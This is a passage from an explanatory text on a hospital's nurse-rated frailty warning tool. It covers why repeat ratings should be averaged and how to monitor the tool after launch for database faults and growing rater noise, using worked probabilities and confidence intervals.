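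If a patient had three admissions rather than two, the correct number should replace the wrong one, but a new frailty rating should not replace an honest earlier one, because people could then ask for new ratings until they got the advice they wanted. For a patient with two admissions whose average rating would be 3, one rating leads to a visit 15% of the time, but at least one of three ratings does so 39% of the time. Averaging all the ratings removes the advantage of asking again.

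### Monitoring after launch

Some faults are easier to see in totals than in single cases. Suppose 40% of the hospital's patients normally have no admissions in the last year, and a database fault turns a tenth of the nonzero counts into zeros. The share of zeros would rise to 46%, and the hospital would need about 500 discharges for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Recalculating the inputs from the original records is much quicker. The fault would make 6% of all counts wrong, so checking 50 patients would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The hospital should make this comparison on live cases soon after launch and after every software update. The comparison will also show some harmless differences, because records change. In Allegheny, for example, staff sometimes changed the suspected perpetrator listed in the record as a case developed.

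Only regular double rating can show whether the nurses' ratings are becoming noisier. Each month, the hospital could pick 20 patients at random, including patients for whom no warning appeared, and have a second nurse rate them independently. If the SEM in the first month's sample is 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4. After six months and 120 pairs, it narrows to about 0.9 to 1.1, which is precise enough to detect a doubling of the noise variance, since that would raise the SEM to 1.4.

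The hospital can also compare nurses using the ratings it already has. A nurse's average over 100 patients has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so a nurse who consistently marks 0.6 points too low should stand out if her patients are similar to the other nurses' patients.

If the noise has changed, the hospital must update the warning as well as investigate the cause, because the figures on the screen assume an SEM of 1. If the noise variance doubled, the chance that a second nurse would change the advice for a patient with two admissions and a frailty of 6 would rise from 10% to 19%. Without an update, the warning would stay the same.
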